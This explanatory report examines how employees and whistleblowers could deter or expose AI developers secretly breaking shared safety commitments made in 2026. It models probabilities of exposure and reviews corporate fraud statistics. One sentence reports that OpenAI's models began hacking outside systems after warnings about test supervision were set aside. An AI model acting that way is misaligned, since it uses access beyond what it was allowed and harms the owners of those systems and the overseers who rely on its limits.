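# Employees and whistleblowers as a check on AI developers' compliance with shared safety commitments

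## Shared commitments among AI developers and what counts as a breach

The few companies that train the most capable AI models are usually called frontier developers, and some laws define them by the computing power they use in training. Since 2024 these companies have made several safety promises, either jointly or in matching form. Such a promise is a shared commitment, whether or not any law enforces it. Keeping one takes time or computing power, or means giving up the lead on a release, so a company that keeps a commitment while a rival secretly breaks it will lose ground to that rival. Secretly breaking a shared commitment while others keep it is defection, and each company that has made such a promise has some reason to suspect the others of it.

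Current or former employees, contractors and advisers with non-public knowledge of a company are often best placed to settle a suspicion that it has broken a shared safety commitment. Such an insider is a whistleblower if they report suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. What a whistleblower could report depends first on what the companies promised, and some important parts of those promises are loosely worded.

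### The promises

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that states which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below a limit the company had set itself. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. They are now mostly of historical interest, though later declarations still cite them.

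Chief executives made the promises of September 2026 in public. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer and that the work of preventing harm needed time to keep up. He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that he agreed and would match the commitment. Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments.

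Anthropic and OpenAI committed to less than "a pledge to slow down" suggests. The blogger Jeroen Vonk, in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (2026), counted three steps in Amodei's plan and classed only the one on evaluators as a commitment; the other two were requests to everyone else. Lau and colleagues write that both companies pledged to slow development, but the specific commitment they describe is access for evaluators. OpenAI then voluntarily went further. It paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later it announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI declared the pause on its own and can end it without anyone's agreement, and neither company attached a penalty to breaking any of its promises.

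This vagueness makes it harder for staff to report a breach. An employee can say whether the evaluators have their badges, but whether the company is "slowing" is a matter of opinion until someone specifies a speed. Amodei seems to have seen the need for more definite rules, because his follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has voluntarily taken toward them. The five principles, as worded in the headings of Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), include evaluators with "employee-like access" and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

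On 29 September President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The term here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026); Trump prefers it.) The company signatories, whom Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names, were Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). They accepted four layers of control:

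1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording that Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces.
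2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that they said it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". For now the accord creates no regulatory requirement, as Mascellino notes, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which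 a company must stop. The control teams and the auditors are the only listed sources of information for the board committee, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem has no stated way to report it to the committee.

The most recent promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore the only companies that have made all four promises.

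The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains both firm and soft commitments by developers. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Developers only "recognize the importance" of reporting lines that protect internal researchers, whereas governments commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. The declaration contains no penalty clause. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that the signatories did not agree on shared risk limits.

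There is reason to doubt how much these commitments constrain the companies. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and setting the terms of their own safety rules, at a time when both needed new capital before going public (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Binding rules were not coming from Congress, where Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Some laws do make parts of developers' promises enforceable, but antitrust law may discourage joint commitments. Lau and colleagues recount that four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on the theory that coordinating a slowdown was illegal. Companies that fear such suits may well prefer to issue parallel statements, which are harder to enforce than a joint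 contract.

### Four kinds of breach

If a company has agreed to pause its largest training runs and starts one anyway, it commits a forbidden act, which is what people usually mean by cheating. Many employees would know about the run, including the staff who allocate computing clusters, the researchers who design the run and whoever approves the bill. The run would also leave job logs, saved copies of the model and invoices. Fewer of these employees could tell that the run was forbidden. A cluster engineer who sees thousands of chips at work for weeks may not know whether the job counts as a new frontier model or as permitted work on an old one, particularly if the company practices compartmentalization, which limits each employee to the information their own task requires.

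Fewer people witness a breach when a company fails to do something it promised, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before a release or appointing the external auditor that the third layer of the White House Accord requires. If the company skips a test, the people who would have run it know, and so does the manager who signed off on the release. But they will find this hard to prove, because a test that nobody ran produces no results file. The employee needs a document showing that the test was due, such as a release checklist with an empty line or a refused request for another week to run it. Even that may not be enough if the promise is loosely worded. Under the Paris Call, a company that turned an evaluator away could reply that an evaluation was not "appropriate" in this instance.

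Companies also make statements about what they have done, and false ones are often the easiest breach to prove. If a company publishes a report that a model is below its danger threshold when the internal test result was above it, comparing the two documents proves the breach. The evaluation staff who produced the result would recognize the discrepancy, as would whoever drafted the report and perhaps the lawyers who reviewed it. Because this group is small, the evidence is strong but the source is easy to identify. False statements also tend to follow the first two kinds of breach. A company that has run a forbidden training job will sooner or later face a question about it from a board committee or a partner, and answering it brings more people into the secret.

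The last kind of breach is a quiet change to the commitment. A company whose model is about to cross a threshold can raise the threshold, or redefine what it measures, and then comply with the new version. Policy and legal staff would know because they draft the text, and the evaluation team would notice the change. Their evidence would be the old version and the messages explaining the edit. It is debatable whether such a change is a breach. A company that announces the change and gives its reasons has withdrawn from the commitment openly, and other developers can respond. The change works as a defection only when rivals keep relying on the old wording.

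Where the text is public, outsiders can catch some changes by comparing copies, although a difference between copies proves little by itself. For example, the Canadian copy of the Paris Call describes a consensus on urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy both add "verification". The Dutch copy, dated a day after the signing, also lists three more states (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and omits Sakana AI. Nothing suggests bad faith, since the Canadian page states that the declaration is still open to endorsements and under revision.

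Changes to a shared commitment are harder to detect when the text is private. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and came away with a voluntary framework for frontier models, which Nolan described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). If the parties rewrite this unpublished framework, only they and their staff would be able to notice.

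### Reports, leaks, resignations and letters

A narrower definition of "whistleblower" is more helpful here than the one newspapers tend to use, which covers anyone who embarrasses an employer, because some of those acts provide more information about a breach than others.

Leaking means passing confidential material outside an organization without permission, whatever the material contains. In late September 2026, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing leaked, and Reuters reported on it. The prospectus interested investors and included warnings about catastrophic risk, but the leak involved no accusation that anyone had broken a promise. A leak can also be whistleblowing, when an insider gives a journalist evidence of wrongdoing in the hope that publication will prompt someone to act.

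An employee who resigns in protest expresses a judgment but may not reveal any new facts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in early September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. His post went viral, and Amodei's essay appeared within days. But Coxon accused the companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, which is a complaint about their declared business and would stand even if both had kept every promise. Open letters usually have the same limitation. A hundred signatures show that a worry is common among people who know the work, but they don't show which company skipped which test.

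Whistleblowing in the strict sense can happen long before the public hears of it. According to a *New York Times* story of 29 September that Lau and colleagues summarize, OpenAI employees warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and executives set the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases. Basu relates that the warnings came months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. They reached people who could have acted in time, but the public learned of them much later, through the press.

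The category also matters to the employee because it affects whether they are legally protected. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making, whether by dismissal, demotion, loss of shares or other retaliation. A leak or an angry resignation post may not be protected, even if it is entirely true.

### What staff see and outsiders infer

Proposals for checking AI developers from outside mostly start with hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that advocates an international halt to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that takes this approach. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft says that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the treaty would have states gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites, watch the supply chain that produces the chips and help verify what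 the chips are doing.

Of the four kinds of breach, hardware monitoring mainly helps detect the first. A large training run needs chips and electricity, and a determined observer can see both, but must still infer what the machines were computing. Skipping a test or altering a sentence in a safety framework requires neither, so an outsider has only indirect signs, such as a suspiciously early release. An employee who asked for another week of testing, however, has the email refusing it. Staff knowledge is more direct because it takes fewer inferences to get from the observation to the breach. It can still be wrong, since an employee may see only a fragment and misread it, or may have a grudge.

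External evaluators, outside organizations that a developer lets examine its models, records or safeguards, fall somewhere in between. With employee-like access, they could see much of what staff see. But the developer controls that access, and a company intent on hiding something has an obvious reason to limit what it shows them. They may depend on an employee to tell them where to look.

Employees' knowledge can protect a shared commitment in two ways. It can deter a breach, because executives who expect an employee to talk may decide against it. If they go ahead, an employee can still reveal the breach to outsiders, but only after the model exists. The detection lag is the time between the start of a breach and the moment outsiders able to act learn of it. If AI capabilities can speed up as sharply within one summer as Amodei describes, a lag of several months could deprive the companies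 that kept their word of most of the promise's value.

A collection of known cases will tend to understate how useful insiders are, because a breach discovered late leaves court files and newspaper stories, while one that an executive decided against leaves almost no record. The size of this bias is hard to judge from the cases alone. It is therefore unclear whether employees mainly deter defection or mainly reveal it too late, and what would have to be true of a company for its leaders to expect exposure before they decide to breach a commitment.

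## When the risk of disclosure deters a breach: a simple model

Leaders considering a breach have to guess whether anyone will expose it while exposure can still hurt them. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, argue that a whistleblower program could make defection from an international AI agreement less attractive, because a defector would be more likely to get caught. The same reasoning applies to companies. But a higher chance of getting caught could still mean 2% or 90%, and a small model helps show what that chance depends on.

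### From witnesses to exposure

Someone must witness the act, recognize it as a breach, report it, and convince a person who can do something about it. Let n be the number of witnesses, counting only those who recognized the act as a breach, and let h be the chance that a given witness reports it and convinces such a person in a given month. If a witness has a 1% chance of reporting in a month and recipients believe half of reports, h is 0.5%.

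In any month, a witness has a chance of 1 − h of producing no credible report. If the witnesses act independently, the chance that none of them produces one in T months is (1 − h) raised to the power nT, which for small h is very close to exp(−hnT). The probability of exposure within T months is therefore

p = 1 − exp(−hnT)

Suppose that h is 0.5% per month and that six months of secrecy would give a company a useful lead. With twenty witnesses, hnT is 0.6 and p is about 45%. With five witnesses, hnT is 0.15 and p is about 14%. These inputs are illustrative, and only measured reporting rates could show whether they are realistic. An h of 0.5% may seem low, since a lone witness would have an even chance of staying silent for more than eleven years.

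Only the product of the three quantities matters. A company that cuts the number of witnesses from twenty to five, for example by putting up information barriers, reduces the risk of disclosure as much as if it had made each witness a quarter as likely to talk.

### Weighing exposure against the gain

Let G be the company's gain from the breach and L its loss if someone exposes it within T months, including any part of the gain it would have to give up. If p is the probability of such exposure, the risk deters leaders who weigh expected gains and losses when pL > G. If L is three times G, p must exceed one third. The break-even point is then about fourteen witnesses, so twenty are enough to deter the breach and five are not.

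| Witnesses | Chance of exposure within six months | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 7.2 |
| 10 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 20 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 78% | 1.3 |

G and L are both hard to estimate for an AI developer. The commitments of 2026 carry no penalties, so L consists mostly of lost trust, departing staff and customers, and rivals who stop keeping their own promises. Leaders who believe that the first company to build superintelligence will win everything may value G so highly that no plausible L outweighs it.

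The condition so far leaves out punishment after month T. By then the company has its model and its lead, but it can still lose money, contracts or executives. Let q be the chance that exposure comes later if it has not come by T, M the loss in that case, and d the weight (between 0 and 1) that leaders give to a loss so far off. The risk of exposure now deters a breach when

pL + (1 − p)qdM > G

In the five-witness case, the first term is only 0.42G. If the witnesses have another three years to speak, which was the median duration of the ongoing wrongdoing in Beri and Baker's cases, then q is about 59% and the second term is 0.51dM. If a late loss is also three times the gain and leaders give it full weight, the expected loss rises to 1.95G and five witnesses are enough to deter the breach. If leaders give it only 30% of its weight, the expected loss is 0.88G, which is less than the gain,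 so the breach is still worthwhile to them.

Leaders may well discount that heavily. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models managers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) who decide whether to act on a report or dismiss it. The longer a wrongful dismissal would take to come to light, the more a manager discounts the liability for it. As the manager's expected tenure shrinks toward zero, so does the discounted liability, and the manager dismisses every report. An AI executive who expects to have sold their shares by the time a breach comes out is in a similar position. A breach could also give an AI company such a decisive lead that nobody is strong enough to impose M, a problem hospitals do not have.

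### What a rival can infer

A rival has to decide whether to keep its own promise without knowing whether the other company has broken the same one. Bayes' rule shows how much a report, or the absence of one, should change the rival's estimate of the probability of a breach. Suppose that estimate starts at 10%, and that a breach has a 45% chance of being reported, as with the twenty witnesses above. Someone may also report a breach that hasn't happened, because they misread partial evidence or hold a grudge, so we assume a 5% chance of a report when there is no breach.

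Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a breach, and 45 of those lead to a report. The other 900 also lead to 45 reports. A report therefore raises the probability of a breach from 10% to 50%. Of the 910 cases without a report, 55 involve a breach, so silence lowers the probability only to about 6%.

If only five people would know, silence is even weaker evidence, lowering the rival's estimate of the probability of a breach from 10% to 9%. Silence alone would lower it to 1% only if a breach had about a 91% chance of being reported. Better vetting of accusations would do little to make silence more informative. If it cut false reports from 5% to 1%, a report would raise the probability of a breach to 83%, but silence would still leave it at about 6%. An honest company would therefore have trouble proving its honesty by pointing out that none of its staff has complained.

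A rival would have a better reason for trust if it knew that a breach required twenty witnesses and that the loss from exposure would be three times the gain. It could then start with an estimated probability of a breach well below 10%, since the company would expect to lose more than it gained. To persuade the rival, though, the company would have to show outsiders which of its staff know what, and few companies would want to do that.

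Asking employees to sign compliance statements could also make their silence more informative. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reviews 28 ways for governments to check that nobody is carrying out prohibited AI research. Its informal ranking by costs and benefits puts whistleblowers first for finding covert projects. For organizations already under monitoring, Scher also suggests periodic statements that no prohibited research is active or planned, signed by five or more employees from different divisions. Someone who would never call a journalist may still refuse to sign a statement they know to be false, and a missing signature would be noticeable.

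Checks other than staff can also contribute to p. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose up to six overlapping layers of verification. They expect the layers that rely on personnel, such as whistleblower programs, to give some assurance with little preparation, while the technical layers still need research. In the five-witness case, adding an independent technical check with only a 25% chance of catching the breach would raise p from 14% to 35%, just over the one-third threshold.

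### Witnesses who wait, and witnesses chosen for loyalty

The formula holds only if each witness decides whether to speak up without considering the other witnesses. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory game in which one player proposed how to divide a pot of money, and only some of the recipients knew how large the pot was. These insiders could reveal its size to the others. When the pot was large, their only reason to do so was altruistic. Close to 60% of insiders spoke up when no one else could, but only 20% did when another insider could have done so instead.

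At those rates, two insiders acting separately would reveal the pot 36% of the time, which is less often than one insider who knew that nobody else would. If h fell to a third of its value, the chance of exposure with twenty witnesses would fall from 45% to 18%, and the developer would again expect to gain from the breach. The drop at a real company could be smaller, because an employee can wait a few months, see that nobody has come forward, and then act, although waiting uses up part of T.

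The effect disappeared when the pot was small and insiders stood to gain from revealing its size. This is a reason to pay whistleblowers, in addition to the obvious one that money raises h. Scher models such payments on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects. A voluntary commitment without penalties generates no sanctions to share, so someone would have to fund the reward separately.

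Witnesses also differ in how likely they are to report, and executives choose many of them. An average h of 0.5% could mean that one employee in twenty has a 10% chance of reporting each month while the rest never will. Twenty witnesses picked at random from such a workforce would expose a breach within six months about 37% of the time, which is still enough to deter it in the example. But if managers can tell who the outspoken employees are and keep them off the project, p falls to nearly zero however many others take part. Employees also choose where they work. Some join a developer because they want it to win, and many own shares that would lose value if a breach came out. Others join because they worry about the technology, and they may be more willing than average to report, though managers planning a breach would presumably keep them away from it.

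Additional witnesses can even weaken a report. In Ercole's model, colleagues largely determine whether management believes the whistleblower, but giving evidence exposes their own conduct to scrutiny, so those who privately think the report is true keep quiet. Protecting the whistleblower's job doesn't change this, so it can produce more reports without making anyone more likely to believe them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who corroborate a report, similar to the leniency that competition authorities offer members of a cartel. The argument is theoretical and illustrated with hospital scandals, but it fits a forbidden training run quite well, because most of the people who could confirm the run helped to carry it out. It fits a skipped safety test less well, because the evaluators who could confirm the omission asked to run the test and were refused.

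### How long large secrets have lasted

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate something like h. Grimes wanted to know whether a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. His formula has nearly the same form as the one above and includes a yearly chance that each participant leaks. He estimated that chance from three secrets that insiders exposed: the PRISM surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and bad forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

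Grimes counted roughly the entire staff of each organization as in on the secret: 30,000 people for PRISM over six years, 6,700 for Tuskegee over 25 years and 500 for the FBI over six years. This gave a yearly leak rate per person of about four in a million in the first two cases and 245 in a million in the third. Even at the lowest rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% over ten years can have no more than about 1,250 members.

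These rates are far below the 0.5% a month in the example. At the FBI rate, the highest of the three, twenty witnesses would have about a 0.25% chance of exposing a breach within six months. But Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts, which lower the estimated rate per person. Counting only the 28 FBI examiners who worked on hair comparison raises the rate to about 0.04% a month and the chance of exposure to roughly 4%. That is still less than a tenth of the example's 45%, so 0.5% looks optimistic by comparison with this case.

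Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives the fullest set of objections to the estimate. Grimes could use only secrets that came out, which makes his leak rate too high. His headcounts make it too low, because most employees of a large organization don't know any particular secret in it. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that the figure for PRISM includes everyone at the NSA, from the director to the janitors. Three cases are too few to show which error is larger.

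Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney disclosed related information. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013. Similarly, the delay in the FBI case came from getting someone to believe the whistleblower and act. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the case, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, so he was reporting for most of the six years that Grimes counts as successful secrecy.

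The most important objection for AI developers, which Hagen takes from the philosopher David Coady, is that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A company that wants to stay ahead for six months succeeds even if the whole story comes out in the seventh. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that arguments like Grimes's cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone. Three people agreeing to skip a test would be a conspiracy of this kind.

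Grimes's paper also contained a mathematical error. Robbins noticed that some of its curves showed the probability that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula for groups whose size changes; his results for groups of constant size stand. The new formula is useful here because breaches tend to gain witnesses as people cover them up. It adds up the witnesses month by month instead of multiplying n by T. A breach that starts with five witnesses and gains five more each month has thirty in the sixth month, and a total of 105 witness-months by the end of that month. That makes p about 41%, compared with 14% if nobody had joined the first five and 59% if all thirty had known from the start.

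*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes's follow-up, keeps another assumption, that the process is memoryless, so someone who has kept quiet for two years is as likely to talk next month as on the first day. This is doubtful. At least 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, although the sample includes only people who reported successfully, and half of the first reports stayed inside the organization. If witnesses mostly speak early or not at all, disclosure would be somewhat more likely within the six-month window than the formula suggests, and less likely during the three years of possible late exposure.

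### Threats against the witness

Employers retaliated in 57–67% of Beri and Baker's cases. Retaliation lowers h, since a witness who expects to lose their job is less likely to speak. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows that threats also limit what the recipient of a report can do with it. In the model, a monitor sees whether an agent misbehaves and can tell a principal, who cannot verify the message. The agent threatens to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

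Suppose an external evaluator inspects a company whenever, and only when, an employee sends a tip. If only one employee knows about the breach, management can tell from an inspection who sent the tip. Management can then threaten to punish that employee after any inspection, and if the threat works, it never has to be carried out. An evaluator who responds too readily to tips will therefore receive none. The rival also has less reason to infer compliance from a lack of tips, because the company whose managers frighten employees most would generate the fewest.

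The evaluator can protect the employee by sometimes inspecting without a tip. If the lone witness has a 0.5% chance of sending a tip in a given month, and the evaluator also inspects at random in 5% of the months without one, only about one inspection in eleven follows from a tip. Management can then infer little from an inspection about whether the employee sent a tip, although ruthless managers might punish the employee anyway. The drawbacks are that most inspections start without any specific suspicion and that the company has to agree to them in advance.

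Raising L to make up for a low p can backfire, even though the deterrence condition depends only on their product. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows this in a model where one person may abuse several others, each of whom decides whether to report. If the punishment is very heavy, an offender who commits one offense has reason to avoid a second. A victim then infers that the others probably have nothing to report, expects no support from them and becomes reluctant to speak. Reports become almost uninformative and crime becomes common, and the paper suggests a lighter punishment as one remedy. The problem is less worrying when twenty engineers watch the same forbidden training run, because each knows that the others saw it too. It is more worrying when a company could break its commitments in several separate teams, and each potential witness would know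 only about the breach in their own team.

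## Statistical studies of employee reporting and its effect on firms

The model's reporting rate of 0.5% a month was an assumption. No one appears to have measured the real rate at AI developers, so the closest evidence is research on ordinary companies, most of it about fraud. Economists know a good deal about who exposes fraud but less about whether fear of exposure prevents it.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

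Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from 2,171 shareholder class actions, because law firms file one almost automatically when bad news lowers a company's share price. They then dropped small and foreign companies, dismissed suits, and settlements below $3 million, which usually mean the suit had little merit. Nearly all the remaining cases settled without an admission of guilt, so "fraud" here includes some gross negligence and perhaps some honest mistakes.

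The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who triggered its exposure. Employees did so in 17% of cases, ahead of the media and non-financial regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 7%). They assigned credit strictly. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower, because the scandal was already breaking when her information became public. Journalists may also have had secret tips from employees, so 17% is more likely to be too low than too high.

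Employees do well in this ranking because they learn about a fraud through their normal work, while a lawyer or a regulator has to look for it. Access to inside information raised the probability of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, and the media's share of exposures rose to 24%. Outsiders seem willing to make the effort to investigate when enough is at stake.

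Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the federal government can collect 15–30% of the money recovered, and the successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. These rewards are especially relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in all other industries, and the gap remained after controls for differences between industries. Dyck and colleagues found no comparable effect from the whistleblower protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but their sample ends two years after the law passed, so it includes few cases in which the protection could have helped.

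In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. This figure may understate the risk to a typical witness, because employees who expected worse would have kept quiet and so would not be in the sample.

### Frauds that nobody caught

All 216 of these frauds had become public. To estimate how many others had stayed hidden, the same economists used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment, meaning an event that changes conditions for some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to their behavior. Andersen had audited Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in October 2001. About a fifth of large US public companies used Andersen at the time, and they all had to find new auditors, who had strong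 reason to scrutinize accounts that Andersen had approved. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for another fraud like Enron's.

The method assumes that fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as at other companies before the scandal. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, because the extra scrutiny came too late to deter them. If, to use invented numbers, fraud then came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would be catching at most a third of all fraud.

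The share of fraudulent companies that ordinary scrutiny catches is "at most" a third because intense scrutiny will have missed some fraud too. If a share f of companies commit fraud, and ordinary scrutiny catches a fraction d of them while intense scrutiny catches a fraction D, the observed rates are fd and fD, and their ratio is d/D. The ratio equals d if intense scrutiny catches every fraudulent company (D = 1) and is larger than d otherwise.

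Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that one quarter of corporate frauds are detected, and inferred that one in seven large public companies was engaged in fraud at any time. They later revised these estimates to one third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%, and one company in ten. The detected share also varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors brought to light to 52% for cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement. A clear weakness is the assumption that Arthur Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. The clients looked no worse on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, but those measures capture only misconduct that had been found or had left traces in the accounts.

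If a third of large frauds came to light and employees exposed 17% of those, they exposed about 6% of all large frauds. That is low for the people best placed to see fraud, but it excludes frauds that an employee's internal report stopped early, because those lead to no class action and never enter the data.

Counts of known frauds also leave out the frauds that employees deter. In a hypothetical example, executives at each of two companies have ten opportunities to cheat. At the first company, staff readily report wrongdoing, so the executives cheat only once, and an employee exposes them. At the second, staff keep quiet, the executives cheat all ten times, and auditors catch three of the frauds. A researcher who collects the known cases will find four frauds and credit auditors with three, although staff at the first company prevented nine.

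Averages based on caught frauds also underestimate how long frauds stay hidden, because they leave out frauds that are never discovered, including any that have run for ten years. Comparisons within the sample, such as the one between healthcare and other industries, are less affected but can still be biased. If rewards deter the frauds that employees can see most easily, the remaining healthcare frauds are harder to see, and the gap between 41% and 14% understates the effect of rewards on reporting.

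### How long frauds last

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits did. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and so exposed about 24% of the detected frauds. The share in the class-action data is somewhat lower, at 17%, perhaps because the ACFE's cases include many small frauds that newspapers would be unlikely to look for.

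The median fraud had lasted 12 months when someone detected it, but the duration depends heavily on who committed it.

| Who committed the fraud | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-level employee | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Manager | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 23 months | $475,000 |

The last row is the relevant one for AI developers because senior executives would normally make the decision to break a shared commitment. Frauds involving false financial statements, the category most similar to a false safety report, lasted a median of 24 months.

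If the chance of discovery is the same every month, a median of 23 months means that about one in six executive frauds is discovered within the first six months. That figure covers discovery by any means, but only among frauds that were eventually caught. If two thirds of frauds are never caught, as the Andersen experiment suggests, the share falls to roughly 6%. This calculation is crude and combines two very different samples, but the result is much closer to the model's five-witness case (14%) than to its twenty-witness case (45%).

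The median duration of fraud was 12 months whether one person, two people, or three or more committed it. This does not necessarily contradict the model, in which each additional person who knows makes exposure more likely, because ACFE counted accomplices and not bystanders. Accomplices have strong reasons to keep quiet and can help each other get around controls.

Companies with a formal reporting channel detected fraud after a median of 11 months and had a median loss of $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at companies without one. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the channel, because companies that set up a hotline probably also have better accountants.

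A more basic problem with applying these figures to AI commitments is that about 90% of the cases involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's own resources, so an employee who reported it was helping the company. Breaking a safety commitment benefits the company, or at least its leaders think so, and they would not welcome a report. After discovering a fraud, companies also alerted their boards in only 25% of the cases and the media in 1%. A rival developer gains nothing from the discovery of a breach if the company keeps it private.

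### What employees say about reporting

Surveys ask employees directly, so they can include misconduct that was never caught. For its *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023), the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American organization that promotes corporate ethics programs, questioned 75,495 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. A median of 65% across countries said they had seen at least one of 26 kinds of misconduct in the past year. Of those who saw any, 72% said they had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

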